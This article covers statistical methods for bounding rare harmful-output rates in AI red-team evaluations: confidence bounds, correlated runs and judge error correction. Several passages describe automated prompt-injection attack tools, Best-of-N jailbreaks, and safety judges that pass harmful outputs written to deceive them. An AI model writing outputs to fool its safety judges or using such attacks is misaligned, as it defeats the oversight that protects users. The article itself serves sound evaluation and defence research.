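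When failures are rare, the bound is about 3.0/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. One failure in the example campaign would raise its bound from 0.03% to 0.047%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) used the Clopper–Pearson method to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model gave no harmful answers at temperature 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero. It gave four at temperature 1.0, and the limits jumped as these occurred.

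Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error equally between a lower and an upper limit. At 95% confidence, each limit gets 2.5%, and the upper limit after a test with no failures is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Standard software often reports this version. Teams should state which version they use, because otherwise two teams with the same failure-free results could publish bounds that differ by almost a quarter.

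### Why the usual error bar shrinks to nothing

Most error bars in AI evaluation come from the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate p̂ as if it varied around the true rate in a bell curve. The 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, regardless of the number of runs. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary, so it estimates no variation when there are no failures. It is still unreliable with one failure. For Opus 4.8's one broken scenario in 129, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 2.3%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.02% to 4.2%.

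The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show its error bars collapsing on a real 20-question test of tool use. In their simulations of 100-question evaluations with known true rates, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The number of failures matters more than the number of runs. Even after 10,000 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width if none of them fails.

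Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice and prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, another approximation. Their simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so they measured each method's average performance over that range. That average is not enough to choose a bound for a safety claim after a clean test. For the example campaign, a one-sided 95% Wilson bound would be 0.027%. If the true rate were just above that, 6.7% of repetitions would come out clean, and the bound would be wrong in all of those. The exact bound is the lowest that keeps the 95% guarantee after a clean test, because every rate below it produces a clean result more than 5% of the time.

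### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

A Bayesian bound needs a prior, a distribution describing the tester's starting beliefs about p. A common choice is Beta(a, b), which counts as having already seen a failures and b clean runs. After n more clean runs, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the 95% bound is the value that p lies below with 95% probability.

With a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before testing. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the resulting bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is again 0.03% for the example campaign. The agreement is partly accidental, because Beta(0.5, 0.5), another prior that statisticians consider neutral, gives 0.019%. Winkler and colleagues point out that symmetrical priors like these put half their probability on rates above 50%, which few people would believe of a rare side effect. Few would believe it of a model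 with safety training either.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the new dye, they chose one with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. With this prior, the 167 clean patients give a bound of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. The prior has the weight of only 28 patients, but its shape matters more because it puts about 80% of its probability on risks below one in 10,000. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the prior, not the patients. A developer could choose a similar prior for its own model and publish a very low bound after little testing. A Bayesian bound is useful only if it is reported with its prior, preferably alongside the result under a more sceptical one.

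Their paper also warns against treating an upper bound as a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-alarm rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that upper bound gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder. The average false-alarm rate under the paper's prior and data was one in 14,000, which raises the chance to 5.3%. Similarly, a team that assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a monitor of harmful outputs will take real alarms less seriously than it should.

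### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, avoids a full prior by comparing just two possible failure rates, an unacceptable rate p_u and a lower, acceptable rate p_s. In Kaur's examples p_s is half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is, by Kaur's account, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result has probability (1 − p_u)^n under the unacceptable rate and (1 − p_s)^n under the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio,

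Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n.

By Bayes' rule, the test multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. When the two candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.073. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher, unacceptable rate from 50% to 7%. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. At such low rates, 520 prompts would usually produce no failures under either hypothesis, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

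To reach a chosen ratio τ, a team needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)) ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

clean runs. With an unacceptable rate of 1%, halving the odds takes 138 runs and cutting them tenfold takes 458. At 0.1%, the numbers are 1,386 and 4,602. If the acceptable rate were zero, Λ would be (1 − p_u)^n, and τ = 0.05 would give the familiar 299 runs for a 1% rate. Against an acceptable rate of 0.5%, those 299 runs cut the odds only by a factor of 4.5. A 95% bound of 1% is therefore much weaker evidence than it may sound if the realistic alternative is a model half as bad.

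Kaur ties τ to the consequences of a wrong decision. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense once the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate are 1/L or lower. With L = 100 and even odds beforehand, τ is 0.01, which takes 915 clean runs for a rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The example campaign's 10,000 clean runs would meet this standard at 0.1% but not at 0.01%, where they reduce the odds only by a factor of 1.6.

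A team limited to N runs can also solve the formula for the rate. When p_s is half of p_u, the lowest unacceptable rate for which N runs with no failures can meet the standard is about −2 ln τ / N, which Kaur calls the boundary. With 100,000 runs and a requirement that the odds fall by half, the boundary is about one in 72,000. Below that rate, even a result with no failures falls short of the standard, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

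### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

One might expect a single observed failure always to be stronger evidence than a clean result. Under Kaur's comparison that depends on the rate. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n runs is

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) · ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^(n − 1).

When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, the first factor is 2, so one failure at most doubles the odds of the unacceptable rate. The following figures come from applying Kaur's formulas to 520 runs.

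| Unacceptable rate | Failures expected at that rate | Effect of a clean result | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 13.7 times toward acceptable | 6.8 times toward acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.0 | 1.7 times toward acceptable | 1.2 times toward unacceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.3 times toward acceptable | 1.5 times toward unacceptable |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1.03 times toward acceptable | 1.95 times toward unacceptable |

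The two effects are equal in size when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence, because the unacceptable rate would probably have produced at least one failure. The rate at which the effects are equal is inversely proportional to n, and falls to about 0.0007% with 100,000 runs.

Kaur's finding that a clean result can outweigh a failure needs careful reading, however, because a single failure does not always count against the model. When the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, one failure in 520 runs favours the acceptable rate, since one is closer to the 2.6 failures expected at 0.5% than to the 5.2 expected at 1%. A clean result favours it more strongly. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, a failure counts against the model but carries less weight than a clean result only when the unacceptable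 rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

These bounds do not address whether a model can produce a certain harm at all. One reproduced failure nearly settles that question, but a test with no failures gives almost no evidence that the model can't produce the harm, however many prompts it covers. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, this question may matter most.

### An audit of eight test suites

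Kaur applied the formulas to eight widely used test suites. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, meaning no failures, on 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. None is large enough to keep that chance below 5% for a model with a failure rate of 0.1%. Such a model would have a 73% chance of a clean result on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, 59% on AdvBench and 12% on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items. Clean results on AdvBench and the largest suite support upper bounds on the failure rate of 0.57% and 0.14%, respectively.

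The suites do worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated how often each suite would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the detection rates ranged from 15% to 59%. Detecting that drop 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer can have enough prompts to show that a new model fails less than 1% of the time, but far too few to show that it is safer than the old one.

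The audit compares suite sizes using assumed failure rates, not measured ones. Kaur acknowledges that published estimates for frontier models are sparse and that the exact percentages depend on the rates assumed. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest, the smallest, checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test. Leaving out SafetyBench would make the audit's results at 0.1% worse. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Without those counts, a reader cannot calculate any of the bounds above.

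Kaur's choice of a 50% reduction makes little difference to the weak result at 0.1%, since 520 clean prompts would have a ratio of 0.59 even against an acceptable rate of zero. The assumption that prompts are independent matters more, because many prompts in a suite share a template, and 520 of them may carry the information of far fewer. The calculation also takes the judge's definition of failure as fixed. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures would raise the rate and could move a category above the boundary. Finally, the calculation assumes that the attacks produce different results on safe and unsafe models.

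The limit of 100,000 runs is the easiest assumption to question. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million answers per model, though from small models that take little compute to run. Even if a test of that size found no failures and every answer were independent, it would reduce the odds of a failure rate of one in a million, relative to one in two million, by a factor of less than five.

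## Correcting for runs that are not independent

The 0.03% bound for the example campaign treats all 10,000 runs as independent, although they come from only 400 scenarios. Suppose one scenario has an agent summarize a web page that contains a planted instruction. Twenty-five safe runs show that the agent usually handles that page safely. They show much less about emails or spreadsheets, because the page's wording, length and placement of the instruction were the same every time. Twenty-five different scenarios would have varied all of these.

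How much this matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 0.03% bound is valid for the average failure rate over the 400 scenarios. It holds even if some fail more easily than others, because unequal failure probabilities make a campaign with no failures less likely than equal ones with the same average. A claim about all the scenarios the team could have written needs a higher bound, since the 400 may by luck have missed the ones that fail.

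### The design effect

Let p be the average failure rate over the whole pool of possible scenarios, and pᵢ the elicitation probability of scenario i. Score a failure as 1 and a safe run as 0. One run of a randomly drawn scenario then has variance p(1 − p). Two runs of the same scenario share the same pᵢ, which gives their scores a covariance equal to the variance of pᵢ across the pool. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is that covariance divided by the variance of a single run:

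ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 if every scenario fails equally often and 1 if each scenario either always fails or never does.

The total score of r runs of one scenario contains r variances and r(r − 1) covariances, so its variance is

r · p(1 − p) · (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

For r independent runs it would be r · p(1 − p). The extra factor, 1 + (r − 1)ρ, is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. Putting that number into the zero-failure formula gives these bounds for the example campaign:

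| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 4,545 | 0.07% |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 1,220 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 0.75% |

Once a run has failed, the chance that another run of the same scenario fails is p + (1 − p)ρ, which is almost exactly ρ when failures are rare. If ρ is 0.3, a red team that reran its rare failures would see about 30% of them again. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's reliability, since it is high when repeated runs of a task agree. For a red team, this agreement means that repeats add less information.

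The 0.25% bound is approximate because the effective sample size matches the variance of the failure count, not the probability of seeing no failures. The approximation is conservative when failures are rare. If ρ is 0.3 because a few scenarios fail in 30% of runs and the rest never fail, the exact bound is 0.22%. If the elicitation probabilities vary more smoothly, following a Beta distribution, the exact bound is 0.12%.

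### Why a clean result leaves ρ unknown

To estimate ρ, a tester compares how much the failure rates differ between scenarios with how much they would differ by chance. In the example campaign, all 400 observed rates are zero, so the tester cannot estimate ρ from them and has to get it from another source. The zeros are consistent with a pool in which every scenario fails once in 100,000 runs, where ρ is 0, and with one in which one scenario in 1,000 always fails, where ρ is 1.

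Earlier tests offer one way to estimate ρ, the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. In Anthropic's July computer-use test, all 15 successes came from one of 14 scenarios, which gives an estimated ρ of 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, even this small correlation produces a design effect of about 15, so the 2,800 attempts carry roughly as much information as 190 independent ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single vulnerable scenario.

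A red team can also run a pilot to estimate ρ. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments that includes the UK and the US, recommends a small trial before the main test, mainly to limit costs. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, where a pilot is harder because a safe system will usually produce no failures in the pilot either. The team may have to test a weaker model or switch off safeguards to see enough failures, and the resulting ρ may not apply to the original system. If the safeguards cut every elicitation probability to a tenth, ρ also falls to about a tenth of its value. If they fix nine in ten vulnerable scenarios and leave the rest unchanged, the failure rate falls just as far but ρ hardly changes.

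If the team cannot justify a value for ρ, it is safest to assume that ρ is 1, which means counting scenarios instead of runs. The resulting bound of 0.75% holds for any ρ, as long as the team drew the scenarios independently. It also applies to worst-of-25, so an attacker with 25 identical tries would succeed on at most 0.75% of the scenarios in the pool. Reliability engineers have a less drastic option, a conservative Bayesian treatment of correlated tests.

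### How well the formula predicts real results

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real benchmark scores. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Error bars calculated as if the problems were independent hardly changed in width, so with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

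A pilot on 15 other questions estimated ρ at 0.74. With that value, the textbook formula predicts that the spread with ten templates will be 2.77 times the spread with 100, but the measured ratio on separate data was 3.52. The formula's prediction was too low because drawing 100 templates used up nearly half of the small pool, so results varied less from one draw of 100 to the next. Correcting for the pool's size raises the predicted ratio to 3.49. A red team that draws its scenarios from a small library needs the same correction.

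The pilot has to be large enough. With six questions, most prediction errors fell between −38% and +20%, while with 15 or more they stayed within about 16% either way. ρ also depends on the model, so a value from last year's model may be badly wrong for this year's. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ for tasks from the same repository was typically about 0.04, but ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the AI systems that Qiu examined.

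Qiu also warns that a good fit does not show why scores vary. The formula fit a third benchmark, MATH-500, when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw. Once Qiu held the mix constant, ordinary error bars were wide enough. A red team should hold the share of each harm category constant before it blames shared templates for unstable results.

### New scenarios or more repeats

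*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a formula for dividing a fixed number of responses between prompts and repeats. For T runs in total and r runs per scenario, the variance of the average is

(r · V_between + V_within) / T,

where V_between is the variance of the elicitation probabilities and V_within is the average variance among runs of one scenario. Only the V_between term depends on r, and it is smallest when r is 1. With 10,000 clean runs and a ρ of 0.3, the split makes a large difference:

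| Scenarios × runs each | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 2,000 × 5 | 4,545 | 0.07% |
| 400 × 25 | 1,220 | 0.25% |
| 100 × 100 | 326 | 0.92% |

Adding runs to the same 400 scenarios would barely help. At a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 400/0.3, or 1,333, so the bound cannot fall below 0.22% no matter how many runs the team adds. Repeated runs help more when outcomes vary a lot within each scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with a fixed number of questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds.

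New scenarios also cost money. If writing and checking one costs as much as C runs, the variance for a given budget is smallest at about

r = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ).

If ρ is 0.3 and a scenario costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per scenario is about five. The example campaign's 25 runs per scenario would be best only if a scenario cost as much as 268 runs. That is plausible for an agent task that an expert builds by hand, but not for a prompt that a model writes in seconds.

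Repe
ats are worthwhile when the question concerns individual scenarios, because a single run gives little information about a scenario's own failure rate. They are also the direct way to measure worst-of-k. Some methods allocate repeats based on the results so far. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), one such method kept returning to prompts whose rates were still uncertain near a 95% threshold. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, it had tried only 26% of the prompts after enough runs to try each one once. A red team that uses such a method should check that every scenario gets at least one run.

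*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a simpler two-step rule based on Neyman allocation. The tester runs every question a few times, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. This rule needs a safeguard when failures are rare, because a scenario with no failures in the first step has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no further runs. If the first step produces no failures at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

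The rule works better for broad groups of scenarios with known histories. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives a version in which each group's number of runs is proportional to its share of real use times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost per run. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks involve email, with a failure rate near 0.1%, and 20% involve payments, with a rate near 2%. Payments should get about 52% of the runs, or 36% if a payment run costs four times as much as an email run.

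### Error bars when some runs fail

Once a test contains failures, the team can estimate the dependence from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The team subtracts the overall failure rate from each run's score, adds up the differences within each scenario and squares each scenario's total. It then sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of runs to get the clustered error. The differences within a scenario mostly cancel if its runs are independent, but accumulate if the runs tend to agree. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 if the questions are treated as independent, which is a design effect of about nine.

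Clustered standard errors are still unreliable for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of up to 100 grouped questions and found that intervals based on these errors missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. When a test finds no failures, the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one.

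The cluster bootstrap fails in the same way. For the example campaign, it would repeat the following steps thousands of times: draw 400 scenarios at random with replacement from the 400 tested, keep all 25 runs of each, and recompute the failure rate. The spread of these rates gives the interval. If the original test had no failures, no redrawn set has any either, and the interval is 0% to 0%. If one scenario had failed, the bootstrap's 95% upper limit on the share of failing scenarios would be 0.75%, while the exact limit is 1.2%.

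Having few groups also makes intervals unreliable, even when failures are common. On SWE-bench, Qiu's bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one. Multiplying the width of the ordinary error bars by the square root of a pilot's design effect restored coverage to at least 93%, but only for success on a single attempt. For pass@16 on ten mathematics templates, coverage reached 76%, so the same correction may not be enough for a team that reports worst-of-k.

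### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all the scenarios' failure rates together. A simple version sets the log-odds of failure for scenario i to β + uᵢ, where β is a common level and the uᵢ follow a bell curve whose width, τ, measures how much the scenarios differ. This method, called partial pooling, gives a scenario with one failure in 25 runs an estimate between its own 4% and the average of the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), software from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the method to runs within questions, questions within topics and topics within broader domains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for tests with fewer than about 20 data points.

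Keller and colleagues applied statistical models of the same family to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their error bars were narrower than those from simple averages but relied on more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide, gives an example of what such statistical models add. A group of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about tables and one with logical arguments. Results on the table task varied more between questions and less between repeats of the same question than results on the logic task. The table task therefore has a higher ρ, and repeating its questions would be less useful.

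A clean red-team test gives almost no information about τ, so the bound depends heavily on the analyst's prior for τ. A hierarchical model is more useful for an older version of the system that did fail. The value of τ fitted to that version can then serve as a starting point for the new one, with the same doubts as any ρ from a different model.

### Near-duplicate attacks

The 0.75% bound assumes that the 400 scenarios are independent of one another. Suppose instead that the red team had produced them from 20 attack templates, with 20 scenarios per template. Each run would then share a template with 475 runs of other scenarios. If the correlation is 0.3 between runs of the same scenario and 0.1 between runs that share only a template, the design effect is

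1 + 24 × 0.3 + 475 × 0.1 = 55.7.

The effective sample size falls to 180 and the bound rises to 1.7%. If runs from the same template always agreed, the campaign would amount to 20 observations, with a bound of 14%.

Automated attack tools can produce this kind of repetition at scale. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write prompt injections. Both attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model to resist one collection or the other and tested it with three attacks it had not seen. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke.

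| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but almost all the evidence that a bigger collection can be worse comes from the top row. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning reversed the result by one task. Even a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two counts came from separate sets of 40 tasks. The tasks were also not typical, because the researchers picked ones that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI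 red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few strategies. To check, they extracted the strategies from each collection and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well these explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. A new tool rewarded for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.6. This supports the explanation but does not show that repetition caused the weaker defence.

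The experiment concerned training, but the same repetition would weaken a test. A model that resists 7,000 rewordings of five strategies has faced closer to five attacks than 7,000. A red team should sort its attacks by strategy, report the number of strategies next to the number of attacks, and treat each strategy as a group when it calculates error bars. It should also keep all variants of an original attack on the same side of any split between pilot and main test. Qiu first split the mathematics templates by difficulty level and later found that other versions of most of the pilot's original questions were also in the test data.

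### Hidden causes of dependence

Some dependence comes from the test equipment, and a team can remove it. If the software caches responses, it may return a stored answer to a repeated prompt, so that 25 apparent runs are one run and 24 copies. A cache that stores only the model's processing of the prompt is harmless, because the model still draws new tokens. A random seed that stays fixed across runs can also produce near-copies. Long answers that match word for word at temperature 1 are a warning sign of either problem. Tests of agents also need a check that the team resets the environment between runs, because a file left over from one run can change the next.

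Dependence on the source of the attacks is harder to remove. If one attacker model writes all 400 scenarios, the set lacks any strategy that model doesn't generate, and more scenarios from the same model may not fill the gap. The same is true of a single template or human expert. NAAIMES advises using diverse test items so that shared quirks have less effect on the results. Using three attacker models follows that advice, but three groups are far too few for clustered standard errors or a bootstrap to measure how much the choice of attacker matters.

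## Correcting for errors in judging

The 0.75% bound for the example campaign is based on scenarios instead of runs, but it still assumes that the judge labelled every output correctly. A judge can raise a false alarm on a harmless output or miss a real failure, and both errors matter most when failures are rare. False alarms can then outnumber real failures because almost every output is harmless, and a few misses may hide every real failure.

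### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes. The table shows the expected results when a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity scores 10,000 runs.

| True failure rate | Real failures | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
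| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 9 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |

Real judges can be much less specific. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that process speech, people labelled 500 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 98.4%, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86.3%. It missed 3 of the 186 harmful outputs, a miss rate of 1.6%, though the study gives the rate as 3 in 500, which counts the safe outputs too. At that specificity, the judge would wrongly flag about 1,370 of 10,000 harmless runs.

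The judge in the example campaign flagged no outputs. At 99.9% specificity, that would happen only about once in 22,000 campaigns, so its specificity on these outputs is almost certainly higher. But the clean result is not evidence of its sensitivity, because a judge that passed everything would have produced the same result.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows both error rates, it can work back from the share of flagged runs to the true failure rate. Let p be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The judge flags a share s of the failures and a share f of everything else, so the flagged share is

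q = s · p + f · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. With the judge in the table above, 30 flags in 10,000 runs give an estimate of (0.3% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.25%. Ten flags give zero, and five give −0.06%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to set negative estimates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the flagged share is below its classifier's false alarm rate of 3.2%. An estimate of zero still needs an upper bound.

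The false alarm rate is also an estimate. If the 0.1% came from one false alarm in 1,000 harmless outputs labelled by people, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. The failure rate estimated from the 30 flags would then be 0.37% at the low end of the interval and negative at the high end.

Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from:

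[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of judged runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people labelled to measure the judge. When p is small, the sensitivity term nearly vanishes. In the example with 30 flags, the 1,000 labelled harmless outputs contribute more than three times as much variance as the 10,000 runs. More runs would barely help, while more labelled harmless outputs would.

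The divisor, s − f, measures how well the judge separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured it for a judge of biology answers and got 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with error rates measured on only one of them, a comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A red team that compares two models should therefore measure the judge's error rates on each.

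### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the outputs, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the share of all runs that the judge flagged. If the judge flagged 0.3% of all runs, and flagged 0.1 percentage points more of the sample than people did, the estimate is 0.2%. This method doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that its estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their simulations covered failure rates from 10% to 90%.

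When failures are rare, a random sample may contain none. If 0.25% of outputs are harmful, 500 random outputs have a 29% chance of containing no failures. If the judge also raised no false alarms among them, the measured error and its error bar would both be zero. Lee and colleagues show that the method also becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates that difference as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, so it suits a red team that has to collect known failures from elsewhere to measure its judge.

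Other methods make better use of the human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and it helps most when labels are few. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses incoming results to choose which items people label. On news headlines, it needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best rival method. However, 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the reduction may not carry over to rare failures.

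Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a limit, and derive how accurate a judge must be for the test to work better with its labels than with human labels alone. If the true rate is 0.05% and the limit is 0.1%, their formula implies that a judge with 90% sensitivity helps only if its false alarm rate is below about 0.02%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be imprecise for rare failures, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy.

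### Missed failures in the example campaign

When the judge flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula has no false positives to subtract, so only the judge's sensitivity matters. If the judge misses the same 20% of failing scenarios every time, perhaps because it cannot read the language of the output, the result bounds only the failing scenarios it can recognize. These are 80% of all failing scenarios, so the scenario-level bound rises from 0.75% to 0.75%/0.8, or 0.93%.

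Independent misses would matter less. If the judge misses each failed run with probability 20%, regardless of its other verdicts, it overlooks a scenario that fails twice only 4% of the time and one that fails three times 0.8% of the time. The 0.75% bound on the average failure rate would not change noticeably, because it already covers the worst case, in which a few scenarios fail in all 25 runs, and the judge would almost certainly flag at least one run of each. The bound on worst-of-25 could still rise to nearly 0.93% if the failing scenarios failed only once each.

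Real misses are probably a mixture of random errors, which a model judge makes when run at a temperature above zero, and errors that depend on the style of the output. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style alone could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If that cut the sensitivity in the example campaign from 80% to 56%, the bound would be 1.3%. The researchers also found that some judges could pass every harmful output when the outputs were written to deceive them, so a clean result from such a judge supports no bound.

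### How repeated runs multiply false alarms

Under worst-of-k, each extra run gives the judge another chance to fail a harmless scenario by mistake. If false alarms are independent, the judge flags a harmless scenario at least once in k runs with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2.5% in 25 harmless runs and 18% in 200. If it wrongly flags 1%, the chances rise to 22% and 87%.

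*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in published attacks, including Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. People labelled 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people confirmed. Four other safety judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these outputs, which were probably harder to classify than ordinary outputs because the first judge had already flagged them all. The study could not measure misses, because nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge had passed.

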